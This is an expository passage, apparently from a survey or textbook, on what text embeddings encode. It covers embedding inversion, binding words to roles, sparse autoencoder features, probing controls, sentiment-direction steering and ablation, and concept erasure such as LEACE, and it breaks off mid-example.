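An embedding can contain far more of a text than cosine similarity shows. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) introduced Vec2Text, which reconstructs a text from its embedding. One network makes a first guess from the embedding, and a second repeatedly corrects it using the difference between the guess's embedding and the target embedding (*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, 2025). In its strongest setting, the method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. After a single correction it had recovered none exactly, even though the embeddings of its guesses already had an average cosine of .96 with the targets. Much of the information about exact wording was therefore in differences that changed the cosine by only a few hundredths.

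*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied the method to newer commercial models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters and at most five corrections. The table shows how many texts the method recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Embedding model | Health questions and instructions | General instructions | Wikipedia | Computer code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
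| OpenAI (small) | 47.4% | 24.5% | 14.4% | 9.8% |
| Mistral | 31.6% | 18.5% | 9.9% | 7.0% |
| GTR-base | 14.8% | 11.1% | 9.0% | 6.0% |

More corrections or a wider search might recover more, so these rates are not an upper limit. They also don't measure how much of the word order comes from the embedding. A network that has learned English could arrange "dog", "bites" and "man" into the more likely sentence without any information about order from the embedding. Common phrasings such as "What are the symptoms of" may also explain the high rates for health texts, as Elaasar and Lopes note. A better test of order would be to reconstruct pairs of equally plausible sentences with swapped roles.

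### Binding words to roles before adding

One way to keep roles in a sum is to combine each word with a vector for its role before adding. The tensor product does this by multiplying every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector. Suppose "dog" is (1, 2), "man" is (3, 1), and the roles of biter and bitten are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, adding the products gives a matrix with one column per role:

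| Sentence | Biter column | Bitten column | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog bites man | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | (4, 3) |
| man bites dog | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | (4, 3) |

Multiplying the first matrix by (1, 0) returns (1, 2), the vector for "dog", so the sum now shows who bit whom. The recovery is exact as long as the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

Binding words to roles this way makes the vectors much larger. If word and role vectors have 300 coordinates each, binding one to the other produces 90,000 numbers. Binding the result to another role, as a sentence inside a sentence would require, produces 27 million. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius add that models of this kind work efficiently only for sentences with a fixed structure.

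Circular convolution keeps the original number of coordinates d by adding up groups of these products:

(x ⊛ y)ₖ = Σⱼ xⱼ yₖ₋ⱼ,

where the index k − j wraps around after reaching the end. A related operation, circular correlation, recovers an approximate version of the word, which one then compares with all known word vectors. The cost here is noise. For random vectors of length 1, even a single bound word comes back with noise about as long as the word's own vector, so its cosine with the original is only about 0.71. Each further pair in the sum adds about as much squared noise again. The number of pairs that one can recover this way is therefore roughly the number of words that simple matching can recover from a plain sum, or about 13 in the earlier example.

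A third method rearranges the coordinates of each word's vector in a fixed way that depends on the word's role. For example, the coordinates might all shift one place to the right for one role, turning (1, 2, 3) into (3, 1, 2), and stay where they are for another. This permutation adds no coordinates and is exactly reversible, so the only noise comes from the other words in the sum.

All three methods make a word less similar to itself in another role. Suppose the vectors for "dog", "bites" and "man" have length 1 and are at right angles, and the roles of biter and bitten have a cosine of c. With tensor products, the cosine between "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" is

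(1 + 2c)/3.

In plain addition, c = 1 and the two sentences have identical vectors. When the roles are unrelated, c = 0 and the cosine falls to one third, even though both sentences are about the same things. Between these extremes, lowering c makes the vectors more sensitive to roles but makes sentences about the same topic less similar.

The methods also require a role for each word. A word's position in the sentence is easy to use as its role, but inserting "yesterday" at the beginning then gives every other word a new role, and the sentence loses most of its similarity to the original. Grammatical roles, such as subject and object, avoid this problem, but a parser has to identify them before the vectors are added.

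## Can a sentence embedding be broken into readable features?

When we build a sentence vector by binding words to roles and adding the results, we know its parts in advance. A trained model's embedding doesn't come with a list of its parts, so researchers have to estimate them from many examples, usually with a sparse autoencoder. SPINE was an early sparse autoencoder for word vectors, and later ones split the vectors of tokens and whole texts into thousands of features.

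### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an embedding x into a much longer list of amounts z, and the decoder uses these amounts to rebuild the embedding:

z = max(0, W x + b)

x̂ = D z + c.

The columns of the matrix D are the dictionary vectors, and b and c are constant vectors. Taking the maximum with 0 replaces every negative amount with zero. Researchers usually use "feature" to mean a dictionary vector together with the amounts the encoder gives it.

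Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimize

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ z_k.

As in sparse coding, the first term measures the residual and the second penalizes using many dictionary vectors. Many versions fix the length of these vectors at 1. The penalty also shrinks the remaining amounts, as in LASSO, so many recent versions drop it and keep only the k largest amounts for each input.

Amounts can't be negative, so the two-dimensional plane from the earlier examples needs four features: positive, negative, large and small. Their dictionary vectors are (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, −0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). If the encoder takes the dot product of a word's vector with each of these and replaces negative results with zero, "magnificent", at (2, 0), gets the amounts 1.41, 0, 1.41 and 0. The decoder returns 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) + 1.41 × (0.71, −0.71), which is (2, 0) again, so "magnificent" is made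 of equal amounts of "positive" and "large".

The main practical difference from sparse coding is speed. Sparse coding solves an optimization problem for every new vector, while an encoder needs only one matrix multiplication. But Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that the feature amounts an encoder computes may not be the best ones the dictionary allows.

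### What happens when a model averages its tokens

Mean pooling suits this kind of decomposition. Suppose an autoencoder splits the vector of each token t into

x_t = c + Σ_k z_tk d_k + r_t,

where r_t is the token's residual. Averaging over all the tokens of a sentence gives

s = c + Σ_k z̄_k d_k + r̄,

where z̄_k is the average amount of feature k and r̄ is the average residual. The sentence embedding is therefore a sum of the same dictionary vectors, with averaged amounts. Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, use this identity, without the constant and the residual, to trace features from tokens to sentences.

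Leaving out the residuals is harmless only if they average out across tokens, as unrelated residuals mostly do in a long sentence. But if the dictionary misses the same component in every token, all of that component remains in the sentence embedding.

The average is also less sparse than the tokens. If each of 20 tokens uses 16 features, the sentence can use up to 320.

Encoding the average of the token vectors also gives different amounts from averaging their encodings. In the plane, "good" has the amounts 1.41, 0, 0, 0 and "bad" has 0, 1.41, 0, 0. Averaging these gives 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0, which shows that the text contains both something positive and something negative. But the two vectors average to (0, 0), which the encoder turns into four zeros. Although both lists rebuild (0, 0) perfectly, only the first shows the mixed sentiment, and that list can't be worked out from the sentence embedding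 alone.

Averaging token vectors can also push a feature below the encoder's threshold. Suppose the encoder computes a feature's amount as max(0, d · x − 0.5), and d · x is 1 for one token and 0 for three others. The average of the four amounts is 0.125. For the average of the four token vectors, d · x is only 0.25, so the feature's amount is 0.

Averaging token vectors before training an autoencoder can still be better for finding features that describe a whole passage. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the internal vectors of Qwen3.5-9B, a text-generating model, using either single tokens or averages over 32 to 512 tokens. They sampled 1,000 features from each autoencoder and checked whether a feature's strongest examples shared a concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. This was true of 34.8% of the features learned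 from averages and 17.2% of those from a standard token-level autoencoder.

The difference was larger when Wang and colleagues looked for passages in which a model backtracks, abandoning one line of reasoning for another. A token-level feature may respond to "wait", which also occurs in "Please wait by the entrance". After they removed such cue words, the autoencoder trained on averages still detected 66% of the cases, while the token-level ones detected less than 5%. These autoencoders differed in their dictionaries as well as in the order of averaging and encoding, so the comparison doesn't show how much the order alone matters. The experiment also used a text-generating model's internal vectors, which may behave differently from an embedding model's.

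### A dictionary for grammar

Tehenan and colleagues studied the embedding models MiniLM, MPNet and multilingual E5-large. They used 20,000 sentences from the Brown corpus, a collection of American English texts. Before building a dictionary, they trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its contextual vector. For MiniLM, a linear probe was right 89% of the time and a small neural network 94%. A linear probe can therefore recover most of the information, although the neural network made about half as many errors.

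With shuffled inputs, the probes did about as badly as guessing. But this baseline doesn't show how much information the vectors contain beyond the word's identity. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a probe that only identified the word could do well. The probes were also run on the vectors of single tokens, so their accuracy doesn't measure what remains after pooling.

For the decomposition, Tehenan and colleagues used a supervised relative of the sparse autoencoder. It is trained both to rebuild each token's vector from a few dictionary vectors, or atoms, and to predict the token's grammatical labels from the amount of each atom used. They looked most closely at a dictionary of 64 atoms for MiniLM. The table shows some of the atoms with the clearest grammatical roles.

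| Words that activate the atom | Most common role | Share with that role |
|---|---|---|
| technical, major, cool | adjective describing a noun | 92% |
| Wheeler, Fuller, Barrow | part of a name | 81% |
| 400, 1500, 1801 | number describing a noun | 63% |
| 1797, 1899, 1806 | part of a phrase such as "in 1899" | 58% |
| openly, simply, undoubtedly | adverb | 50% |

The atoms are clearly readable, but their link to grammar is unsurprising because they were trained to reflect it. They also reveal little about meaning. "Technical" and "cool" activate the same atom, and "superb" and "dreadful" could too. Knowing only that a sentence has an adjective, a noun and a verb doesn't tell a reader what it is about.

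The dictionary is also too small to describe the vectors completely. MiniLM's vectors have 384 coordinates, but combinations of 64 atoms span at most 64 dimensions. Any part of a vector outside those dimensions ends up in the residual.

To find out what survives pooling, Tehenan and colleagues gave each atom a score,

a_k = z̄_k (d_k · s).

Without a residual, these scores would add up to s · s, the squared length of the sentence embedding, so each score would be one atom's contribution to that squared length. A score can be negative if its atom partly cancels others.

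Nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most, and punctuation contributed little. Tehenan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that contributions reflect semantic importance. But the scores also depend on how often each kind of word occurs, so numbers may contribute little to the average sentence simply because most sentences don't contain any.

Three atoms dominated the sentence embeddings, and none is among the ten that Tehenan and colleagues list as having the clearest grammatical roles. These three may represent the offset that all vectors share, since an atom that is active in every token and points along the average direction gets a high score. If so, much of what survives pooling in this dictionary doesn't distinguish one sentence from another.

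### Searching with learned features

Features can be useful for search even if nobody has named them. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the token vectors of search models, using ordinary web text and no search queries. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features and kept only the 16 largest feature values for each token. They represented a document by adding up each feature's values over all tokens and taking the square root of each sum.

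They then treated the features as if they were words and ranked documents with BM25, a standard formula for word-based search. BM25 adds up a score for each term that the query and the document share:

IDF × f (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁K).

Here f is the term's frequency in the document (in Latent Terms, the square root from above), K is larger for longer documents, and k₁ is a constant. In Latent Terms, the feature's strength in the query also multiplies the score. The factor IDF gives more weight to rare terms. If n of N documents contain the term, it is

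IDF = log [(N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)].

In a collection of a million documents, IDF is about 9.2 for a term that appears in 100 of them and 2.2 for a term that appears in 100,000. The fraction limits the effect of repetition. With k₁ = 1.2 and a document of average length, a term that appears 10 times counts about twice as much as one that appears once.

Clavié and colleagues tested the method on 15 standard datasets, using a score that is 1 if the top ten results are in the best possible order. They also used LIMIT, a benchmark by Weller and colleagues that exposes the weaknesses of models with a single vector per text. Word-based search does well on it. The table shows the average score on the 15 datasets and the share of LIMIT's relevant documents among the first 20 results.

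| Model | Standard datasets: usual scoring | Standard datasets: Latent Terms | LIMIT: usual scoring | LIMIT: Latent Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | .415 | .474 | 2.7% | 51.0% |
| Nomic | .521 | .526 | not reported | not reported |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | .547 | .500 | 85.7% | 83.2% |

Contriever and Nomic normally compare texts using one vector for each. GTE-ModernColBERT keeps a vector for every token and matches each query token with its most similar document token. BM25 with ordinary words scored .419 on the standard datasets and 94.9% on LIMIT.

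The features therefore contain much of what the models need for search. The slight advantage with Nomic is weak evidence, because Clavié and colleagues tuned BM25 to each dataset, and cosine similarity has no such settings. On LIMIT, Contriever found about 19 times as many relevant documents with Latent Terms as with cosine similarity. (The paper's text says over 25 times, but its own figures don't support this.)

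The method depends on training for search. Using a version of BERT without this training, it averaged only .245 on the standard datasets.

Clavié and colleagues conclude that single-vector models are limited by how they score documents. But Latent Terms replaces cosine similarity with BM25 and also reads the token vectors before the model averages them, so its success doesn't show that the pooled vector contains the same information. In the plane example, the token vectors show that a text contains both "good" and "bad", but no scoring formula could recover this from their average at (0, 0).

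Earlier work trained an autoencoder directly on the single vectors of a search model. Clavié and colleagues report that the autoencoder's features were interpretable, but search results became substantially worse. This is consistent with the view that pooling loses information, but it isn't conclusive because that system scored documents with a dot product, which Clavié and colleagues found unsuitable for such features. A better test would train autoencoders of the same size on the token vectors and the pooled vectors of one model, and score documents with BM25 in both cases.

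Clavié and colleagues had a language model sort a search model's features into three groups. About a third respond to a particular word, such as "bridge". Another 10% respond to one idea expressed in different words, such as "buy" and "purchase". The rest respond to a broad topic, such as archaeology. The first group may explain much of the success on LIMIT, where matching words is enough.

### Splitting the finished embedding

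Some researchers have addressed this question more directly by training autoencoders on the finished embeddings of whole texts. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, did this with 90 million texts and two current embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features.

The largest Gemini dictionary contains features for both broad and very specific topics. Peng and colleagues looked for features that are active almost only when a broader feature is, and found chains such as from food to potatoes to hash browns, or from music to jazz to John Coltrane. So a single vector can contain readable information about a text's subject at several levels of detail.

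The dictionary uses 128 features per text, and the Gemini embeddings have 3,072 coordinates. With this many coordinates and a dictionary of this size, the earlier estimate for random vectors, d/(2 ln N), implies that simple matching can find about 130 vectors in a sum. An encoder works much like simple matching, so 128 features per text is near the most we could expect it to detect reliably. Real features overlap more than random vectors do, but training can adapt the encoder to them.

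Lamsiyah and colleagues describe LangSAE, a method that uses such features in practice. It removes the components associated with a text's language from pooled multilingual E5 embeddings, which is meant to help a search in one language find documents in another. The same features would be essential to a model that has to answer in a particular language, so whether a feature is useful depends on the task.

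### Embeddings that are readable by design

One can also train a model to produce embeddings with readable parts, instead of decomposing finished ones. Opitz and Frank (2022), in *SBERT studies Meaning Representations*, did this with a sentence-embedding model whose vectors have 384 coordinates. Their version, S³BERT, has 15 blocks of 16 coordinates, each for one aspect of meaning, such as negation, semantic roles (who does what to whom) or quantifiers like "all" and "some". The other 144 coordinates form a residual block for everything else.

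For training, Opitz and Frank converted 1.5 million sentence pairs into graphs of their meaning and measured how similar each pair's graphs were in each aspect. The first part of the training objective makes the cosine between two sentences' negation blocks match the similarity of their negations, and does the same for the other aspects. The second part keeps the cosine between the whole embeddings close to that of the original model. Opitz and Frank report that the new embeddings measure sentence similarity as accurately as the original ones.

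Because the blocks don't overlap, the dot product of two embeddings splits exactly into contributions:

e · e′ = F₁ · F₁′ + … + F₁₅ · F₁₅′ + R · R′.

This can help explain why a model scores two sentences as similar. For a sentence and its negation, most blocks should be similar, but the negation block should differ. But a block shows only how similar two sentences are in one respect, so the negation block doesn't show what either sentence negates. Individual coordinates within a block still have no meaning of their own, because rotating the block leaves its cosines unchanged.

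Another design makes every embedding a sum of known vectors. *iBERT* (Anand, Alshomary and McKeown, 2025) gives each token in the vocabulary eight fixed "sense vectors". For each sentence, a transformer assigns these vectors non-negative weights. With mean pooling, the sentence embedding is a weighted sum of sense vectors, with no residual. Since the weights depend on context, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" can still have different embeddings.

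Anand and colleagues tested the model only on writing style. On a benchmark covering 45 aspects of style, it scored 37.5% with mean pooling, compared with 31.6% for an ordinary BERT model they trained on the same data. It was worse than the BERT model at recognizing whether two texts have the same author when the models could read up to 512 tokens. Although the embedding is an exact sum of sense vectors, someone still has to work out what each vector stands for before the sum is readable.

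The most direct design makes each coordinate of the embedding the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether the text mentions a place. Benara and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer the questions. Tehenan and colleagues point out that such methods require someone to choose the questions first.

A sparse autoencoder can avoid this step. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, passed documents through Llama 3.3 70B, a text-generating model, and used an autoencoder with about 61,500 labelled features to describe each token. They represented a document by the highest value of each feature across all its tokens. An average would dilute a feature that occurs only once in a long document, but the maximum keeps it visible. However, this method creates a new embedding and doesn't explain the embeddings of any other model.

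### Features that change with the dictionary

Autoencoders with different dictionary sizes often find different features, which is evidence against treating those features as the real parts of an embedding. A larger dictionary often replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. In a related problem, absorption, a narrow feature activates in place of a broad one on some inputs where the broad feature should be active.

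Peng and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that begin with "a". The table shows how often it was active, depending on the word's first two letters.

| Dictionary size | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |

The larger dictionary also has separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", which are active for about 80% to 90% of the corresponding words. Their vectors contain part of the direction for "a", so the encoder can describe a word with one feature instead of two, which training for sparsity favors. An inactive feature therefore doesn't show that the embedding lacks the information.

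The features also depend on the training data and even on the random numbers used to start training. The number of active features, k, can also have a large effect. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment with artificial data made from 128 known features, in which an autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. For real embeddings, nobody has a list of the true features to compare with.

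Peng and colleagues reply that this variation is compatible with a fixed set of underlying features. They assume that every embedding is a sum of at most K features from a large dictionary, and that texts combine these features in sufficiently varied ways. They then prove that any smaller dictionary that rebuilds all embeddings exactly must use at least twice as many features for at least one text. For example, merging "tree" and "sidewalk" into one feature would make the dictionary smaller, but describing a tree in a forest would then require a second feature to cancel the sidewalk.

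In practice, autoencoders are too small to contain every feature and rebuild the embeddings only approximately. For this case, Peng and colleagues prove that a well-trained dictionary of size m still recovers the most common features. A feature i is certain to be among them if

p_i ≥ C × (p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + … + p_M),

where the features are in order of frequency, p_i is the share of texts that contain feature i, M is the total number of features, and C is a constant. A larger dictionary makes the sum on the right smaller, so it should keep the common features and add rarer ones.

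The experiments partly confirm this. Two directions counted as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7. Of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 features, 72.6% for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different data shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while the directions from PCA mostly had no match. Chance can hardly explain the matches, because even the closest of 131,072 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.09 with a given direction in Gemini's space. But matching directions can still be about 45 degrees apart, so they aren't necessarily the same.

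In the "a" example, the broad feature also became reliable again in the largest dictionaries. The temporary decline disappeared when Peng and colleagues set k, the number of active features per text, as high for the smaller dictionaries as for the largest one. This suggests that splitting may mostly come from setting k too low.

These results are good evidence that features are less arbitrary than critics have claimed, but many features did not match, especially between dictionaries trained on different data. The tests are only indirect evidence about the role of random numbers, because the dictionaries they compare also differ in size or training data. Lamsiyah and colleagues also note that a feature's label can be wrong even if the feature keeps reappearing.

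### Are the labels right?

A label is a guess about when a feature is active, so it has to hold for new cases. Jiang and colleagues had a language model write each label from ten phrases in which the feature was active and ten random ones in which it wasn't. Random phrases are an easy test. If a feature responds to pets in general but the ten active examples happen to be about dogs, the label "mentions of dogs" would fit all twenty phrases. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend testing labels on difficult cases, such as texts about cats, and checking whether the same label would fit other features equally well.

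Their survey also cites an experiment that applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights. In several settings, the usual automatic scores for interpretability were about as high as for trained models. This may be because the vectors still reflect which words a text contains, as with the untrained version of BERT, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "bridge" that is easy to label. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature comes from anything the model has learned.

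Dictionaries can also contain features that no single label fits. In Peng and colleagues' 4,096-feature Gemini dictionary, one feature responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The 131,072-feature dictionary had separate features for the films and the electrical devices.

### When a simpler method is enough

Critics also point out that simple methods often do as well as sparse autoencoders when we already know what we are looking for. Lamsiyah and colleagues compare two studies of text classification. In one, autoencoder features did better than the vector of a text's last token. In the other, the advantage shrank when the researchers compared the features with a probe that combined the original vectors of all tokens. The autoencoder may have looked useful partly because the first study used a weak baseline.

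Another benchmark tested ways to make a text-generating model answer in a chosen language. Subtracting one average vector from another, as in the simplest sentiment axes, scored 84.5 on the original vectors and 42.3 on autoencoder features. The two methods changed different layers of the model, so the autoencoder may not be responsible for the whole gap, but the result gives no reason to train one for this purpose. A few hundred labelled sentences are also enough to build a good sentiment axis without an autoencoder.

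The main reply is that autoencoders are more useful for discovering features than for measuring known ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a probe when the target is known, and using an autoencoder when a large set of reusable features would help answer many questions or find something unexpected.

Jiang and colleagues tested this by hiding ten artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones. Some of the ten were in Croatian and full of emojis, and others discussed the rules of baseball in slang. They found the hidden patterns by looking for features that often occurred together but had unrelated labels. A language model that read the texts directly found the patterns in only some of its ten attempts, depending on the order of the texts. A probe could also have detected Croatian or emojis, but only if someone had thought to look for them.

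## Does a readable direction show what the model uses?

A direction that a probe or a sparse autoencoder finds shows what we can read from a vector, but the model may compute its output without it. Suppose a later part of the model responds only to the position of the vector x along a direction u. If we move x by an amount ε along another direction d, the position becomes

u · (x + εd) = u · x + ε (u · d).

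If d is perpendicular to u, the move has no effect. A probe could still read sentiment accurately from d, because positions along two perpendicular directions can correlate across texts. A probe can also pick up something that only accompanies the label, as DENSIFIER's sentiment axis did with topics in news text.

### Checking what a probe has learned

Some probes succeed by memorizing. A probe for parts of speech could learn that the vector for "walk" gets the label "verb" without reading anything grammatical from it, as *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving every word in the vocabulary a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. They define the probe's selectivity as

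accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that accurately predicts both linguistic labels and randomly assigned ones may do so because of its own capacity to learn. Hewitt and Liang found that on part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, meaning that their accuracy dropped more when the labels were random.

But selectivity can mislead. A probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. That small gap made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The control task is based on the assumption that the vectors contain no information about the random labels. But if a vector identifies its word, it also determines the word's random label, so a high control score may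 come from the vectors rather than the probe.

Another control shuffles the labels among the examples. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) did this ten times and compared the probe's error with the average error on shuffled labels. Shuffling can also target a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether copying an internal vector from a model's written reasoning into another run would produce the right answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The paper therefore shuffled labels only among vectors from the same position, and all 50 probes still did better on the real labels.

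Testing a probe on a new domain rules out some other confounds. For example, the sentiment axis from hymns also worked on Facebook posts. But all these controls test only what the probe reads, so a probe could pass them by relying on information that the model never uses.

### Changing the vector

To test use, researchers change the vector inside the model and observe the output. If d has length 1, there are three common ways to do this:

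- Steering adds a chosen amount of the direction: x + αd.
- Ablation removes the vector's component along the direction: x − (x · d)d.
- Patching gives the vector the position that another text's vector x′ has: x + (x′ · d − x · d)d.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used all three on GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of text-generating transformers. They looked for a sentiment direction with five methods, using template film reviews that contained either two positive or two negative words. The first three methods were a difference of averages, a linear probe (here a logistic regression) and the first component from PCA. The fourth, k-means, splits the vectors into two clusters without using labels and takes the line between their centers. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a direction so that patching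 along it changes the model's output as much as possible.

In the first layer of GPT-2, the five directions had cosines between .73 and .99 with one another and at most .02 with a random direction. The table shows how well sentiment can be read from each method's direction and how well patching along that direction changes the output. To test the reading, Tigges and colleagues took the tokens with the most extreme positions along the direction in ordinary web text and had GPT-4 judge their sentiment. To test the effect on the output, they patched along the direction in one layer of Pythia 1.4B and counted how often the predicted sentiment flipped.

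| Method | Extreme tokens with the expected sentiment | Template reviews flipped | Real reviews flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 78% | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 81% | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Difference of averages | 80% | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 89% | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| DAS | 86% | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Random direction | not reported | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Logistic regression read sentiment slightly better than DAS, but its direction flipped the model's output on less than a third as many real reviews. So the best direction for reading sentiment may not be the best one for changing the output. DAS has an advantage in changing the output because it trains on it, and Tigges and colleagues warn that it can overfit or push vectors into positions that never occur naturally. But overfitting can't fully explain the result, since the DAS direction was learned from template reviews and still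 worked on real ones.

The ablation test used real reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia 2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer lowered accuracy to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost about three quarters of its above-chance accuracy. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

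Much of the sentiment information was in the commas' vectors. Removing the direction from those vectors alone lowered accuracy by 18 points, and replacing each of them entirely with an average comma vector lowered it by 19, so nearly everything the commas contributed to this task seems to lie along one direction. A word's position along the direction also depends on context. In 96% of 27 examples with negated words, such as "never fail", the word's position along the DAS direction switched sides between layers 1 and 10 of GPT-2.

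These experiments left part of the model's performance unexplained. After the ablation, accuracy was still 12 points above chance. Tigges and colleagues also patched the parts of GPT-2 that they had identified for the template task. Replacing the whole vectors flipped 97% of predictions, but changing just the sentiment direction flipped only 58%. They also couldn't tell whether they had found one universal sentiment direction or only the strongest common component of several more specific ones.

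### Later tests of sentiment directions

Newer models give similar results. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) removed an axis for valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, from three language models. Accuracy at identifying sentiment fell by as much as 37.2 points, in Qwen3-8B, while removing random directions of equal length lowered it by at most 0.88 points. The paper claims only that the direction plays a role while the model runs, and does not claim to identify the mechanism that uses it.

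However, random directions are a weak control for ablation. Removing a unit direction d from a vector x reduces the squared length of x by (x · d)², so the change is larger for directions along which the vectors vary more. In E5-large, for example, the sentiment axis held nearly 70 times as much variance as an average direction, so removing it would change the vectors far more than removing a random one.

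*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* scaled each removal to change the vector as much as a random removal would. The paper notes that this equalizes the size of the change but not its effects on later layers. It also steered models by 1% to 5% of each token vector's length. A sentiment direction learned from labels consistently had a larger effect than the emotion directions or the average of 50 random ones. The emotion directions also moved the output the expected way, but they overlapped so much with the sentiment direction that this effect may not be specific to emotion.

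Other work suggests that a single direction leaves out part of sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the model's vectors for positive and negative versions of the same event. It splits the differences between these vectors into a shared direction and a remainder that varies with usage, and describes the remainder with a few more dimensions.

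A single sparse autoencoder feature can also detect one thing in the text and have a different effect on the model. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) explains that the encoder determines when a feature is active, while the decoder determines what it adds to the model's vector. A label based on texts that activate the feature therefore describes only when it is active. In Llama 3.1 8B, features in early layers mostly matched recognizable input tokens, and features in late layers mostly matched output tokens.

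Liu and Deng used the decoder to predict which token a feature should promote, then set the feature to zero. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the layer and model, this changed the token's score more than removing another feature of matched size did. The prediction was usually right about that token. But there was no particular reason to expect the comparison features to affect it, so the test doesn't measure how much either feature matters to the output as a whole.

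### What remains after a direction is gone

Even if a model uses a direction, removing it may leave much of the feature behind. An early example came from attempts to remove gender bias from word vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) measured a word's bias by its position along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". They estimated a gender direction from ten pairs of gendered words and removed it from the vectors of all words that are not gendered by definition, such as "nurse".

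Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that gender bias was still easy to recover from debiased word vectors. They took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original vectors, then split their debiased vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, down from 98.3%.

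This is possible because removing one direction barely changes most similarities. For two word vectors x and y, the new dot product is

x · y − (x · d)(y · d).

If two words have positions of 0.2 and 0.3 along the gender direction, removing that direction lowers their dot product by only 0.06. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". The number of a word's neighbors that had a male bias therefore still correlated strongly with the word's own original bias (.69 after debiasing, compared with .74 before).

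These tests used the most strongly biased words, so they probably overstate how much one could recover for an average word. The classifier may also have partly used features that correlate with gender, such as occupation. But an automated system that sorts job applications could use those features just as well, which is Gonen and Goldberg's concern.

### Erasing everything a linear probe can read

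*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method of the same name with a stronger guarantee. It rests on a proof that a linear classifier can't beat one that ignores the vectors if, and only if, every class has the same average vector. (Here a classifier's performance means its loss under any convex training objective, such as that of logistic regression.) LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. For two classes whose averages differ by δ, its formula simplifies to

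x − δ [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / (δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ),

where μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix. The method changes the vector along δ but reads the amount to remove along Σ⁻¹δ, which is generally a different direction. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that ordinary ablation is the special case in which the vectors average to zero and vary equally in all directions, without correlations between coordinates.

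The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. In the earlier two-dimensional example, "good" and "bad" are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and "large" and "small" are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both pairs average to (0, 0), so a logistic regression trained to tell sentiment words from size words would give both coordinates zero weight. A nonlinear classifier could still separate them, because the product of the two coordinates is 1 for the sentiment words and −1 for the size words.

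Giving two groups the same average embedding also doesn't ensure that a classifier treats them equally. When researchers applied LEACE to BERT embeddings of short biographies, a linear classifier could no longer predict gender, and accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the profession classifier recognized their profession fell from .198 to .084. But after the researchers retrained that classifier on the edited embeddings, the gap rose to .158.

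Information can also remain linearly readable within groups. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, study chest X-rays, where the aim is to detect a collapsed lung without revealing whether the patient has a chest tube. Suppose 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of the others, and that after erasure some direction gives the score

1 × (collapsed lung) − 0.6 × (tube).

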